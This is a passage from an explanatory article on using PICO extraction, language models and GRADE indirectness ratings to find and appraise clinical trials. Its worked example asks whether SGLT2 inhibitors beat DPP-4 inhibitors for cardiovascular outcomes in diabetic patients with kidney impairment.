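*Trialstreamer* (Marshall, Nye and colleagues, 2020) applied a model trained on EBM-NLP to all of PubMed. The system looks for new reports of randomized controlled trials in humans, extracts the phrases for each PICO element, expands abbreviations and looks the phrases up in a large index of medical synonyms. By June 2020 its database held 673,191 trial reports. The system automated the first two steps of extraction and stored a sentence stating each trial's main finding, but Marshall and colleagues left structured results for later work.

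The researchers checked the standard terms against labels made by volunteers for Cochrane. Recall was 73% for populations and 78% for interventions, but precision was only 28% and 52%. Much of the apparent error came from the reference labels, which typically included only the most important concept in each trial. Terms such as "Patients" and "Placebo" counted as wrong. When a doctor rechecked 100 abstracts, precision was 79% for populations and 84% for interventions. A relaxed test that accepted the next broader or narrower term raised the scores slightly, but it would also accept "diabetes" for "type 2 diabetes".

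Trialstreamer had grown to over 821,900 trials by April 2023, according to *Trialstreamer* (2023), a short guide to the database. In 2025 the Epistemonikos Foundation (2025) gave the public access to ED-Trials, a similar resource that combines trial records from multiple sources. There are still few continuously updated databases on single topics, and *Topic-specific living databases of clinical trials* (2026) identifies the lack of accessible, standardised, machine-readable trial data as a key barrier.

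Cochrane took the opposite approach and had people label its systematic reviews. Beecher and colleagues explain that Cochrane's specialists either train the group responsible for a review to label it or label it themselves, after which a group member who knows the subject checks the labels. The labels come from a vocabulary of over 200,000 terms that merges five existing vocabularies, according to *Developing an ontology centred on the PICO model* by Last, Beecher and colleagues. A copy of Cochrane's search guide in APU Libraries' *Using Cochrane Library* puts the number of searchable reviews at over 6,000, more than the guide mentioned earlier does.

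These labels record a term's role as well as its meaning. In an example from Cochrane, "Diabetes Mellitus" is the population in some reviews and an outcome in others, and a user can search for either role alone. However, the labels apply to whole reviews. A review labelled "type 2 diabetes" may include one trial in patients with healthy kidneys and another in patients with damaged kidneys, and the label doesn't distinguish them.

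Labelling every trial by hand would take far more work. Cochrane's *PICO webinars Feb 2017* (2017) proposed that people label the reviews and software label most of the studies inside them. Cochrane has since announced that it chose two AI tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions for a study of how such software can help with evidence synthesis.

### Language models on the same task

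Hao and colleagues tested Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model with about three billion parameters, on two tasks. In recognition, the model labels a whole sentence with the element it describes. In extraction, it returns the phrases that describe each element. For recognition they used two collections of labelled sentences, PubMed-PICO with 76,713 and NICTA-PIBOSO with 6,025, and for extraction they used EBM-NLP. They dropped the comparison category from PubMed-PICO because researchers report comparisons inconsistently and the category overlaps with interventions, so the study gives no score for the C in PICO.

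The researchers compared three kinds of prompt. The first contained two worked examples, the second told the model to reason step by step (chain of thought), and the third told it to follow several lines of reasoning (multi-path). They then used the chain-of-thought prompt to train the model further in three ways. LoRA leaves the original model unchanged and trains small sets of additional numbers. QLoRA does the same with the model compressed to save memory, and "freeze" retrains only the last two layers. The table gives F1 in percent for population / intervention / outcome, averaged over three runs.

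| Method | PubMed-PICO, recognition | NICTA-PIBOSO, recognition | EBM-NLP, extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two examples | 66.1 / 24.5 / 77.5 | 33.3 / 7.6 / 68.4 | 76.1 / 78.3 / 65.2 |
| Chain of thought | 77.1 / 70.4 / 84.5 | 48.3 / 46.4 / 84.7 | 81.3 / 75.2 / 65.3 |
| Multi-path | 54.8 / 21.5 / 41.6 | 54.6 / 20.2 / 40.5 | 56.2 / 55.0 / 75.6 |
| LoRA | 91.7 / 87.7 / 92.8 | 72.5 / 72.4 / 96.6 | 79.1 / 78.7 / 73.1 |
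| QLoRA | 91.6 / 87.7 / 92.7 | 71.9 / 74.0 / 96.4 | 79.3 / 79.3 / 74.0 |
| Freeze | 91.4 / 86.6 / 92.0 | 69.2 / 68.5 / 96.0 | 79.2 / 75.5 / 71.1 |

Further training greatly improved recognition, but the gains in extraction were smaller. The F1 for populations even fell, from 81.3% with the chain-of-thought prompt to 79.3% with QLoRA. The multi-path prompt scored best for outcomes but did badly almost everywhere else. Because the differences between prompts were so erratic, a prompt that works for one element may not work for another.

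It is unclear how strict the extraction scores are, because the methods section describes exact matching but the results tables label the scores word-level. Zhou and colleagues trained a different model on EBM-NLP and got only 39% for outcomes under exact matching, on a smaller set of abstracts, so 74.0% looks more like a word-level score. If so, the 2018 model is the fair comparison, and QLoRA improved on it by about 8 points for populations, 14 for interventions and 11 for outcomes.

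Hao and colleagues also gave examples of errors but did not count how often each type occurred. In the *H. pylori* trial, the model missed "antisecretory drugs", which does little harm because it found both drugs by name. It also missed "LCM" in the sentence with the cure rates, which is more serious because the 88% cure rate is then not linked to any treatment. In another trial, in which 78 women received the anaesthetic lidocaine with or without fentanyl, the model returned the drug names without their doses. When classifying whole sentences, it labelled a report of how many men regained urinary continence as a description of the population.

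All of these results come from one small model, which may have seen the public test data during its original training, so they are a poor guide to what the best models can now do.

### Linking is harder than finding

For the third step, *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (Tan and D'Souza, 2026) tested two much larger models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, on the full text of 52 papers from five fields. The models were asked first for single facts, such as the country or the sample size, and then for facts that belong together. When the models read one paper at a time, F1 for single facts about the study's setting was 50% for GPT-5.2 and 62% for Qwen3-VL. It fell to 20% and 30% when they had to combine those facts correctly. Both models had an F1 of zero for the complete record of a result, which includes both variables, the statistical method, any conditions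 and the size of the effect.

Most of the errors were in how the variables were linked. Of 4,430 wrong answers in the tasks on pairs of variables, 688 had the right two variables but swapped cause and effect. In a narrower set of 2,403 wrong answers, 518 attached a genuine pair of variables to the wrong method, effect or condition. In the running question, a similar error would be to attribute the DPP-4 inhibitor's event rate to the SGLT2 inhibitor.

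These papers reported correlations and similar associations, often dozens per paper, and one person prepared the reference answers. A trial with two arms and one main outcome should be easier, and both models are about a year old. Even so, one result is relevant to RAG, where the model usually receives text from many studies at once. When Tan and D'Souza put all the papers from a field into one prompt, average F1 fell from 35% to 18% for Qwen3-VL and from 28% to 24% for GPT-5.2, so extracting from each study separately is safer.

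### What the abstract leaves out

EBM-NLP and Trialstreamer's trial reports consist of abstracts, so an extraction can score perfectly and still describe the population incompletely. Recall measures only how many of the relevant phrases in the abstract were found. If the researchers excluded patients with poor kidney function but mentioned this only in the paper's methods section, omitting it doesn't lower the score. Marshall and colleagues faced a similar limit in judging the quality of trials. They gave each trial one overall score for risk of bias because abstracts often don't describe details such as how the researchers randomised participants.

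The full text usually lists the exclusion criteria, which limit who could join the study, and has a table describing the people who did join, as they were at the start. Suppose a trial of an SGLT2 inhibitor admits anyone with type 2 diabetes and a filtration rate of at least 45. The abstract may just say "adults with type 2 diabetes". The criteria allow some patients with moderate renal impairment (a rate of 30 to 59), but the table might show that only 80 of the 1,000 participants had a rate below 60.

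The full text also tends to define combined outcomes such as "cardiovascular events", and it may report results separately for patients with impaired kidneys. Registry entries are another source, since researchers normally list eligibility criteria when they register a trial. However, *Topic-specific living databases of clinical trials* describes registry data as uneven in quality and format, and an entry written before the trial starts cannot show who enrolled.

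If a system has only the abstract, it should record kidney function as "not reported" when the abstract doesn't mention it. An empty field could be misread as "no restriction" or "normal kidneys", and each reading would lead to a different decision about whether the trial applies. The system can then fetch the full text for the trials where the missing detail matters. Fetching it for every trial would use more resources and give the model many more results to link correctly.

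## When a study counts as evidence for the question

Once a system has the PICO elements of a question and a study, it can list the differences between them. Nearly every study differs from the question in at least one element, so the system also needs a way to tell which differences matter. The standard method in medicine is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which researchers and guideline developers began working on in 2000. Cochrane and the World Health Organization both use it.

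GRADE users rate their certainty about a treatment's effect on one outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized controlled trials starts at high. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* lists five reasons for lowering the rating, each by one or two levels: risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistency between studies, publication bias and indirectness. Risk of bias concerns whether a trial got the right result for its own participants. Even a flawless trial can leave a doctor with low certainty because of indirectness, which is doubt about whether the result holds for the patients, treatments and outcome in the question.

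*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) defines indirectness as "a mismatch between the target PICO and the current best evidence", where the target PICO is that of the clinical question. Directness is how closely the two correspond. It depends on the study the investigators carried out, which may not be the one they planned. They may have wanted a wide range of patients but enrolled only low-risk ones, or planned a long follow-up but run out of money.

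People who write systematic reviews can largely avoid the problem, because they choose their own question and include only studies that fit it. But guideline developers and RAG systems have to answer the questions that doctors and patients bring them, using whatever evidence exists.

Under GRADE, a mismatch between the study and the question lowers certainty only if the user judges it likely enough to change the treatment's effect substantially.

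### How a mismatch in each element affects certainty

Guyatt and colleagues give a rough likelihood for each element, based on expert judgement rather than measured frequencies. The examples in the last column apply them to the running question.

| Element | Likelihood of lowering certainty | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Low | Normal kidneys instead of moderate renal impairment |
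| Intervention | Intermediate | Many participants stopped taking the SGLT2 inhibitor |
| Comparison | Substantial, if an effective treatment already exists | Placebo instead of a DPP-4 inhibitor |
| Outcome | High for surrogates | Blood sugar instead of cardiovascular events |

On this ranking, trial B, which had the wrong population, is probably the most useful of the three imaginary trials in the earlier table, and trial C, which measured blood sugar, is probably the least.

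Population comes lowest because a treatment's relative effect seldom differs between groups of patients. Guyatt and colleagues would not usually lower certainty just because a trial's participants were somewhat older than the target patients or had coexisting diseases. Exceptions tend to have a biological reason. In 2020 and 2021, trials showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. The omicron variant then replaced the earlier virus, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised it much less well. Nobody had tested the drugs in patients with omicron, but the guideline panel decided that the old trials were now very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the drugs. In a similar case in GRADEpro's *GRADE Handbook*, a panel needed an answer about bird flu but had trials of antiviral drugs only for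 seasonal influenza, so it lowered certainty by two levels.

Interventions can differ in dose, length, route or the skill of the person providing them. Small differences often don't matter. For example, GRADEpro would not lower the certainty of evidence because people took simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, at night instead of in the morning. Participants who don't take the treatment are a bigger problem. In a colonoscopy trial with more than 84,000 participants in Norway, Poland and Sweden, investigators invited only some people for screening. The invitation reduced the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, or about 2 cases per 1,000 people over ten years. But many of those invited never came, and in Poland only 33% did. In an analysis of the Norwegian participants, having the test reduced the risk by an estimated 45%, or about 6 cases per 1,000.

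A health minister deciding whether to pay for a screening programme needs to know the effect of inviting people to have a colonoscopy. Someone deciding whether to have a colonoscopy needs to know the effect of having one, although that estimate carries more risk of bias because people who accept an invitation may differ from those who ignore it. The trial's main result, which measures the effect of the invitation, is therefore direct evidence for the minister and indirect evidence for the individual.

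The usual problem with comparisons is that a trial uses a placebo when doctors already have an effective drug. Guyatt and colleagues also describe trials in which investigators chose a poor active comparator or used it badly. Eight trials of newer antipsychotic drugs compared them with haloperidol at a fixed 20 mg a day, well above the recommended dose, which exaggerated the new drugs' advantage in side effects. In seven of 49 US trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, investigators began enrolling patients into a control treatment after an earlier trial had shown that another treatment worked better. Industry was the main funder of all seven. A program that compares only drug names would accept the haloperidol trials as a perfect match for a question about haloperidol.

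A study may measure an outcome at a different time than the question specifies, which is a less serious mismatch than measuring a different outcome. In one review of whether a programme for aggressive behaviour still worked after nine months or more, the trial of relaxation training had measured behaviour at three months. GRADEpro lowers certainty by one level in this case. According to the 2011 GRADE guidance, reproduced in MAGICapp's *How to rate indirectness*, one could argue for either one level or two.

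### Surrogate outcomes

A surrogate outcome is a laboratory value or sign that researchers measure in place of an outcome patients feel. Researchers often use surrogates because they change before patients have heart attacks or die, so trials can be smaller and shorter. For diabetes, GRADEpro lists blood glucose and HbA1c as surrogates for symptoms, hospital admissions, and cardiovascular and other complications.

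How far to lower certainty depends on how close the surrogate is to the outcome in the causal chain. In patients with kidney failure, blood levels of calcium and phosphate are far from a heart attack in that chain, so GRADEpro lowers certainty by two levels. Calcium deposits in the heart's arteries are closer, so it lowers certainty by one.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the best-known warning about this reasoning. After a heart attack, patients who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, including encainide and flecainide. The link between the surrogate (extra beats) and the outcome (sudden death) looked direct and plausible. The investigators first checked whether a drug suppressed the extra beats in each patient, then assigned the patients for whom it worked to either continue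 the drug or switch to placebo.

The full results for the two drugs appeared in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking placebo (3.5%). That is about 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients treated. The drugs had already improved the surrogate outcome in these patients before the comparison began.

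Suppose a doctor had asked in 1988 whether these drugs prevent deaths after a heart attack. A search could have found studies with the right patients, the right drugs and a placebo group, but with the extra beats as the outcome instead of deaths. The extra beats went away, so the obvious conclusion was that the drugs prevent deaths, when in fact they increased them. Lowering certainty by two levels would have rated that evidence as low, meaning that the true effect may be quite different, but would not have given the doctor a reason to expect harm.

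Most surrogates do not fail this badly. DPP-4 inhibitors are an example of a more typical failure. They lower blood sugar, which would lead a doctor who relied on that measure to expect a benefit, but *The effect of DPP-4 inhibitors, GLP-1 receptor agonists and SGLT-2 inhibitors*, an analysis of 23 trials, found that they did not reduce any of the heart or kidney outcomes it examined compared with placebo.

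### Real trials for the running question

Real trials are messier than the three imaginary ones. In the table below, canagliflozin and dapagliflozin are SGLT2 inhibitors, and linagliptin, saxagliptin and sitagliptin are DPP-4 inhibitors. Glimepiride is an older diabetes drug from a third class. CANVAS is a pair of trials that the investigators analysed together.

| Trial | Population: type 2 diabetes, moderate renal impairment | Intervention: SGLT2 inhibitor | Comparison: DPP-4 inhibitor | Outcome: cardiovascular events |
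|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREDENCE | Mostly | Yes, canagliflozin | No, placebo | Yes |
| CANVAS | Partly, mostly better kidneys | Yes, canagliflozin | No, placebo | Yes |
| CARMELINA | Partly, high heart or kidney risk | No, placebo | Yes, linagliptin | Yes |
| CAROLINA | Partly, high heart risk | No, glimepiride | Yes, linagliptin | Yes |
| Dapagliflozin against saxagliptin | Partly, patients on metformin | Yes | Yes | No, HbA1c |
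| DIVERSITY-CVR | Partly, early-stage diabetes | Yes, dapagliflozin | Yes, sitagliptin | No, HbA1c, low blood sugar and weight |

CREDENCE's population comes closest to the one in the question. *Class effects of SGLT2 inhibitors on cardiorenal outcomes* reports that the trial's 4,401 participants had type 2 diabetes and kidney disease, with an average filtration rate of 56, and that 59.8% were below 60. *Treatment strategies to reduce cardiovascular risk in persons with chronic kidney disease* gives a hazard ratio of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.95) for cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke with canagliflozin. A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups, so 0.80 means a rate 20% lower than with placebo.

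CREDENCE is good evidence that canagliflozin prevents cardiovascular events in patients much like those in the question, but it contains no information about DPP-4 inhibitors. A smaller limitation is that the participants had a lot of protein in their urine, which many patients with the same filtration rate do not. Another is that the investigators stopped the trial early because the drug was working, which tends to exaggerate an effect, according to GRADEpro.

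The wider evidence shows a slightly smaller benefit. *Network meta-analysis on the effects of finerenone versus SGLT2 inhibitors* combined trials in patients with both diabetes and kidney disease and found a relative risk of 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90) for major cardiovascular events with SGLT2 inhibitors against placebo. The relative risk for hospital admissions with heart failure was 0.60, so the size of the benefit depends on which cardiovascular events are counted. Another analysis, *Network Meta-Analysis on the Effects of SGLT2 Inhibitors Versus Finerenone*, drew on nearly 25,000 such patients from seven placebo-controlled trials or programmes of SGLT2 inhibitors. These drugs clearly work better than placebo, so any uncertainty about the running question concerns something else.

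CANVAS tested canagliflozin in 10,142 people with type 2 diabetes and high cardiovascular risk. Participants needed a filtration rate above 30, according to *The Efficacy and Safety of Canagliflozin by Frailty Status*, so some had moderate kidney impairment. But *Pleiotropic Effects of Sodium-Glucose Cotransporter-2 Inhibitors* describes the participants as being at low risk of kidney failure. *Sodium-Glucose Co-transporter-2 Inhibitors and Nephroprotection in Diabetic Patients* reports a hazard ratio of 0.86 (0.75 to 0.97) for cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke. This result supports an answer about patients with impaired kidneys only if canagliflozin protects the heart about equally well whether or not the kidneys are impaired.

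CARMELINA covers the other half of the question. Its investigators wanted to test linagliptin in patients with kidney disease because earlier trials had included too few of them, according to the trial's design paper, *Rationale, design, and baseline characteristics of the CArdiovascular safety and Renal Microvascular*. The *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit* gives a hazard ratio against placebo of 1.02 (0.89 to 1.17) among 6,979 participants. The trial supports the claim that linagliptin has little effect on the heart, good or bad, in such patients.

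In CAROLINA, 6,033 participants took linagliptin or glimepiride for a median of six years, and *DPP-4 Inhibition and the Path to Clinical Proof* reports no significant difference in cardiovascular events between the two groups. The trial is nearly irrelevant to the running question because no participant was assigned to an SGLT2 inhibitor, even though it has an active comparator and a long follow-up, which usually make a trial more useful.

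The last two trials compare the two classes directly. In *Dapagliflozin versus saxagliptin as add-on therapy in patients with type 2 diabetes*, HbA1c fell by 1.20 percentage points with dapagliflozin and 0.88 with saxagliptin over 24 weeks. The participants were taking metformin, which doctors restrict in patients with poor kidney function, so few probably had badly impaired kidneys. *Efficacy of dapagliflozin versus sitagliptin on cardiometabolic risk factors in Japanese patients* reports the DIVERSITY-CVR trial, in which 24.4% of the dapagliflozin group and 13.8% of the sitagliptin group reached a combined target for HbA1c, avoidance of low blood sugar and weight loss. About half of each group reached the HbA1c target, and the difference came from weight. These trials can support an answer about blood sugar or weight over six months, but neither can show which drug prevents more heart attacks.

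No large trial appears to have assigned patients to one drug class or the other and then counted cardiovascular events. Guyatt and colleagues observe that placebo comparisons are especially common in trials that companies run to get a drug approved. An ordinary clinical question therefore seems to have no direct answer, and a doctor has to infer one from trials that each compare one class with placebo.

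### Comparing two drugs through placebo

If one trial compares drug A with placebo and another compares drug B with placebo, a statistician can estimate how A compares with B. The simplest way, often called the Bucher method, is to divide one result by the other:

HR(A against B) = HR(A against placebo) / HR(B against placebo)

Using CREDENCE for the SGLT2 inhibitor and CARMELINA for the DPP-4 inhibitor gives 0.80 / 1.02 = 0.78. The uncertainty of both trials carries over into the result. On the logarithmic scale, the squared standard errors add up:

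SE² = SE(A)² + SE(B)²

This gives a 95% interval of about 0.63 to 0.98. The estimate favours the SGLT2 inhibitor, but the interval is wider than either trial's and only just excludes no difference. This worked example uses only two trials, whereas a proper review would analyse all the relevant ones.

Two treatments can each clearly beat placebo and still be hard to tell apart when they are compared only through their placebo trials. In GRADEpro's example, the relative risk of a blocked heart bypass graft, compared with placebo, was 0.74 for low-dose aspirin and 0.55 for medium-dose aspirin, and both confidence intervals excluded 1. Dividing 0.55 by 0.74 gives a relative risk of 0.74 in favour of the medium dose, but the confidence interval runs from 0.52 to 1.06, which includes 1.

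The calculation also assumes that the two sets of trials are similar in everything that affects how well the drugs work: the patients, the other treatments they took, and how the investigators measured the outcome. You can't confirm this from the numbers. CREDENCE and CARMELINA used the same combined outcome, but nearly everyone in CREDENCE had protein in the urine, while CARMELINA also admitted patients because of their heart disease. If SGLT2 inhibitors protect the heart better in patients with protein in their urine, 0.78 overstates the benefit for patients without it.

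Since this assumption is always open to some doubt, GRADEpro lowers certainty by at least one level for every indirect comparison, and by two if differences between the trials could plausibly explain the result. *Association of different positive end-expiratory pressure selection strategies with all-cause mortality*, the plan for a review of ventilator settings, sets out the GRADE rule that confidence in an indirect comparison is the lower of the confidence ratings for the two direct comparisons behind it.

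A network meta-analysis extends the method to many drugs and trials at once. The analysis of 23 trials with 181,143 participants found 12% fewer cardiovascular deaths with SGLT2 inhibitors than with DPP-4 inhibitors (a relative risk of 0.88), as well as a lower risk of major cardiovascular events. The result is in the same direction as that of the two-trial calculation, but the participants match the question less closely, since many had healthy kidneys and some did not have diabetes.

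Official bodies are often sceptical of this kind of evidence. Monnereau, Jarne and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Advances and Challenges in Indirect Treatment Comparisons*, examined 195 indirect comparisons in the published opinions of the French committee that assesses new medicines. Only 13.3% of the comparisons, and 4.2% of the network meta-analyses, influenced the committee's decision. The committee most often objected to differences between the studies or a risk of bias (59% of cases). AstraZeneca, which submits such comparisons, funded the work. Half of the opinions were about cancer drugs, and some of the comparisons had no shared control group, so the diabetes comparison is stronger than most of these.

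Core GRADE leaves indirect comparisons to network meta-analysis, but Guyatt and colleagues describe a simpler approach that would also fit here. Reviewers wanted to compare burosumab, a drug for a rare bone disease, with conventional treatment, but had only a placebo-controlled trial. They reported the placebo result as the largest benefit one could expect over conventional treatment, and lowered certainty by one level. By the same reasoning, the benefit of SGLT2 inhibitors over placebo is the most one could expect over DPP-4 inhibitors, provided that DPP-4 inhibitors do no harm. The CARMELINA result suggests that the real difference is close to that maximum.

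### The objection that no patient matches a trial

None of the six rows in the table of real trials matches the question on every element, which is a problem for a system that insists on a match. There is a general argument that such a system could never work:

1. No patient is exactly like the participants in any trial.
2. A trial is evidence only about patients who are like its participants.
3. Therefore no trial is evidence about any patient, and strict matching would leave doctors with nothing.

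The first premise is true. Even a patient who took part in CREDENCE differs from the average participant in age, weight and medical history. Whether the second premise is true depends on what "like" means. If it means alike in every respect, the premise is false, because most differences between people don't change what a drug does. If it means alike in the respects that change the result, the premise is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because many patients are like a trial's participants in those respects.

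A difference between patients can change the result in two ways. It can change how well the treatment works, which makes it an effect modifier, or it can change the baseline risk, which is the chance that the patient will have the event without the treatment.

Baseline risk is the easier of the two to handle, because a doctor can correct for it with arithmetic. If RR is the relative risk, then

events prevented per 1,000 patients = 1,000 × baseline risk × (1 − RR)

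A drug with a relative risk of 0.8 prevents more events in patients with a higher baseline risk. Among 1,000 patients with a baseline risk of 20%, 200 would have an event without the drug and 160 with it, so the drug prevents 40 events. Among 1,000 patients with a baseline risk of 2%, 20 would have an event without the drug and 16 with it, so it prevents 4. The relative effect is the same in both groups, but a doctor has to treat 25 patients in the first group to prevent one event and 250 in the second. If the drug causes a serious side effect in 10 of every 1,000 patients, the first group might accept that risk, but the second probably would not.

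A trial in high-risk patients can be good evidence for a low-risk patient, as long as the answer uses the low-risk patient's own baseline risk. The canagliflozin trials offer some support for this. *Primary and Secondary Cardiovascular and Kidney Prevention With Canagliflozin* pooled CANVAS and CREDENCE and compared participants who already had cardiovascular disease with those who did not. The hazard ratios for death from any cause were similar, at 0.86 and 0.84 respectively. A language model that repeats "20% fewer events" to both kinds of patient quotes the trial correctly but omits the absolute benefit each can expect, which depends on their baseline risk.

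Effect modifiers are harder to correct for, because someone must have measured the effect in both groups. In the running question, kidney function is the obvious candidate. SGLT2 inhibitors act through the kidneys, and damaged kidneys filter less glucose, so one would expect the drugs to lower blood sugar less in patients with kidney damage. *Favorable pleiotropic effects of sodium glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors*, which compared patients taking the two classes, found a weaker effect at filtration rates of 60 or below.

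The drugs appear to protect the heart about as well when kidney function is worse. *Effects of SGLT2 inhibitors on cardiovascular outcomes* pooled trial results for cardiovascular death or admission with heart failure by stage of kidney disease. The reduction was 30% at filtration rates of 45 to 59, 23% at 30 to 44, and 29% at 15 to 29. The test for a difference between the stages gave a P value of 0.71, which means that variation of this size would be common by chance if the effect were the same at every stage. Kidney function thus modifies the effect on one outcome and apparently not on another, so a system needs a separate list of effect modifiers for each combination of drug and outcome.

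That analysis covers only patients whose kidneys were already impaired, and it measures a different outcome from heart attacks and strokes. A comparison with patients who had healthier kidneys means setting the 0.86 from CANVAS beside the 0.80 from CREDENCE. The two are close, but comparisons between trials are weaker than comparisons within one, because the trials may differ in other ways. *Core GRADE 3* (2025) includes whether a comparison is within or between trials among its main criteria for believing that an effect differs between groups. The others are the P value of the test and whether the researchers named a few suspected modifiers in advance, along with the direction they expected.

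A supporter of strict matching could object that these tests often have too few patients to detect a real difference, and that for many characteristics nobody has run one. Guyatt and colleagues accept the second point. If nearly all the evidence comes from younger people, reviewers cannot test whether older people respond differently and have to reason from biology, which they call "less secure". Such reasoning was well grounded for the covid-19 antibody drugs, but for the SGLT2 inhibitors it could have led doctors to withhold a useful drug.

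If an untested difference between a study and the question looks important, it is a good reason to lower certainty but a poor reason to discard the study. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of dialysis patients who need a new heart valve. They can have a mechanical valve, which requires long-term anticoagulants, or a tissue valve, which does not. Observational studies comparing the valves in these patients provided only very low certainty evidence about bleeding. The reviewers then looked at five randomized trials of the anticoagulant warfarin against placebo in other kinds of patients, where warfarin roughly tripled the rate of bleeding. They lowered the certainty of this evidence because the population was different, but it was still moderate. A filter that accepted only studies of dialysis patients would have excluded these trials and kept the weaker observational studies.

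For the running question, this approach gives an answer a doctor can act on, provided the answer also states that the comparison is indirect. In CARMELINA, 12.4% of the participants taking linagliptin had a cardiovascular event over a median of 2.2 years. If we treat the indirect hazard ratio of 0.78 as a relative risk, about 97 in 1,000 such patients would have had an event on an SGLT2 inhibitor instead of 124, or 27 fewer. The interval runs from about 3 to 46 fewer. For patients at half the risk, the central estimate would be about 14 fewer per 1,000.

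### Whether an evidence grade covers directness

Developers have begun to automate this kind of appraisal. On 10 July 2026, OpenEvidence (2026) announced EvidenceGrade, which rates the published evidence behind each answer on its platform and shows the doctor the rating. The company says EvidenceGrade builds on GRADE and is meant to cover the many clinical questions for which no expert group has formally appraised the evidence.

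Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* gives an account of the method from Daniel Nadler, the company's chief executive. The system first classifies the question to see whether it is suitable for grading, then scores all the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance. OpenEvidence trained the model to weigh the strength of the study designs, the consistency and precision of the results, and how directly the evidence applies to the question. The result is a single letter:

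| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best achievable designs for the question, such as randomized trials, rigorous systematic reviews or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Appropriate designs with notable limitations, such as modest sample sizes or surrogate outcomes |
| C | Weaker designs such as narrative reviews, or stronger designs with several serious limitations |
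| D | Case reports, laboratory data or reasoning from mechanisms |
| U | No grade possible |

The grade is designed to account for directness, but the published definitions cover it in much less detail than study design. They mention surrogate outcomes but not a mismatched population or a placebo in place of an active drug. An answer that relies on a surrogate can still receive a B, which OpenEvidence describes as moderate evidence. GRADE users would also rate the evidence as moderate if the surrogate is close to the outcome, but as low if it is distant.

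The letter is also hard to interpret when an answer contains more than one claim. Suppose a doctor asks the running question and the answer cites CREDENCE and CANVAS. An A would be fair for the claim that SGLT2 inhibitors reduce cardiovascular events, but too high for the claim that they do so more than DPP-4 inhibitors, because neither trial tested a DPP-4 inhibitor. iatroX's *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE* reports that OpenEvidence recognises part of this difficulty, namely that one answer often combines claims about diagnosis, treatment and safety, which formal GRADE would rate separately. iatroX sells a competing product, but it credits OpenEvidence with calling the feature a "first attempt".

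A doctor who sees a lower grade, such as a B, can't tell from it whether the trials were small or whether they measured blood sugar instead of heart attacks. Small trials make the answer to the doctor's question imprecise, while trials that measured blood sugar answer a different question, perhaps very precisely. A simple test would be to keep the cited trials the same and change one element of the question, for example from "better than placebo" to "better than DPP-4 inhibitors". If the grade stays the same, it reflects only the trials themselves, not how directly they address the question.

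BMJ Best Practice points out that people cannot apply GRADE mechanically and that two of them may reasonably reach different conclusions from the same evidence, so even a perfect system would have no single correct grade to aim for. GRADE provides a record of the reasons for a grade, which lets a reader disagree with one step and accept the others. Showing the four PICO elements and marking any mismatch would preserve more of that record than a letter grade does. This would require rating trials individually, whereas GRADE users normally rate all the evidence on an outcome together. Researchers at the University of Porto have proposed a tool called INDIRECT for rating the directness of individual randomized trials, as reviewers already do for risk of bias.

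## Searching and ranking studies by PICO

A system can judge the directness only of studies that its search finds. It can use the PICO elements first to retrieve a manageable set of candidates from a database of millions of records, and then to rank them so that the most direct ones reach the language model. Experienced searchers usually leave outcomes out of the search, even though outcomes are the PICO element whose mismatch is most likely to lower certainty.

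### Building a Boolean search

In a Boolean search based on PICO, the searcher puts OR between synonyms for the same element and AND between the elements, so that a record must contain at least one term for each element. Systematic reviewers search this way. Clinicians often type just two or three unstructured terms, which tends to return many results, a lot of them irrelevant, according to *Sensitivity and Predictive Value of 15 PubMed Search Strategies*.

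The table builds a search for the running question one line at a time. The last column applies the search to the six real trials compared earlier, assuming that each trial's record mentions only its own patients, drugs and outcomes.

| Line added with AND | Terms linked by OR | Trials it would remove |
|---|---|---|
| Population: diabetes | type 2 diabetes, type 2 diabetic, T2DM | None |
| Population: kidneys | renal impairment, renal insufficiency, kidney disease, CKD | CAROLINA, both HbA1c trials, perhaps CANVAS |
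| Intervention | SGLT2 inhibitor, canagliflozin, dapagliflozin, empagliflozin | CARMELINA |
| Comparison | DPP-4 inhibitor, linagliptin, saxagliptin, sitagliptin | CREDENCE, and CANVAS if it is still there |
| Outcome | cardiovascular events, MACE, myocardial infarction, stroke | None left to remove |

A real search would still return some results, such as a network meta-analysis that names both drug classes. But it would miss CREDENCE and CARMELINA, the two placebo-controlled trials used to calculate the indirect hazard ratio of 0.78.

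A better search for this question puts both drug classes on one line with OR, so a trial of either class qualifies. Combined with the diabetes and kidney lines, this line finds both trials. It also finds many trials that compare one class with placebo on blood sugar, which the system has to rank lower.

### Why searchers leave out outcomes

Each line added with AND also removes relevant studies whose records happen to lack its terms. Let *r*_P be the share of relevant studies with a population term in their records, and define *r*_I, *r*_C and *r*_O in the same way. The recall of a search on all four elements can't be higher than the smallest of these shares. In the worst case, where no study lacks more than one element, the losses add up:

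recall = 1 − (1 − *r*_P) − (1 − *r*_I) − (1 − *r*_C) − (1 − *r*_O)

Frandsen, Bruun Nielsen and colleagues estimated these shares in *Using the full PICO model as a search tool for systematic reviews* (2020). They randomly selected Cochrane reviews on either diseases of the upper gut and pancreas or pregnancy and childbirth. They then checked whether the PubMed and Embase records of the studies in those reviews contained terms for each element. Embase is another large medical database. Records lacked terms for comparisons and outcomes more often than for populations and interventions, and they lacked outcome terms most often. The researchers therefore supported the existing advice not to search for outcomes.

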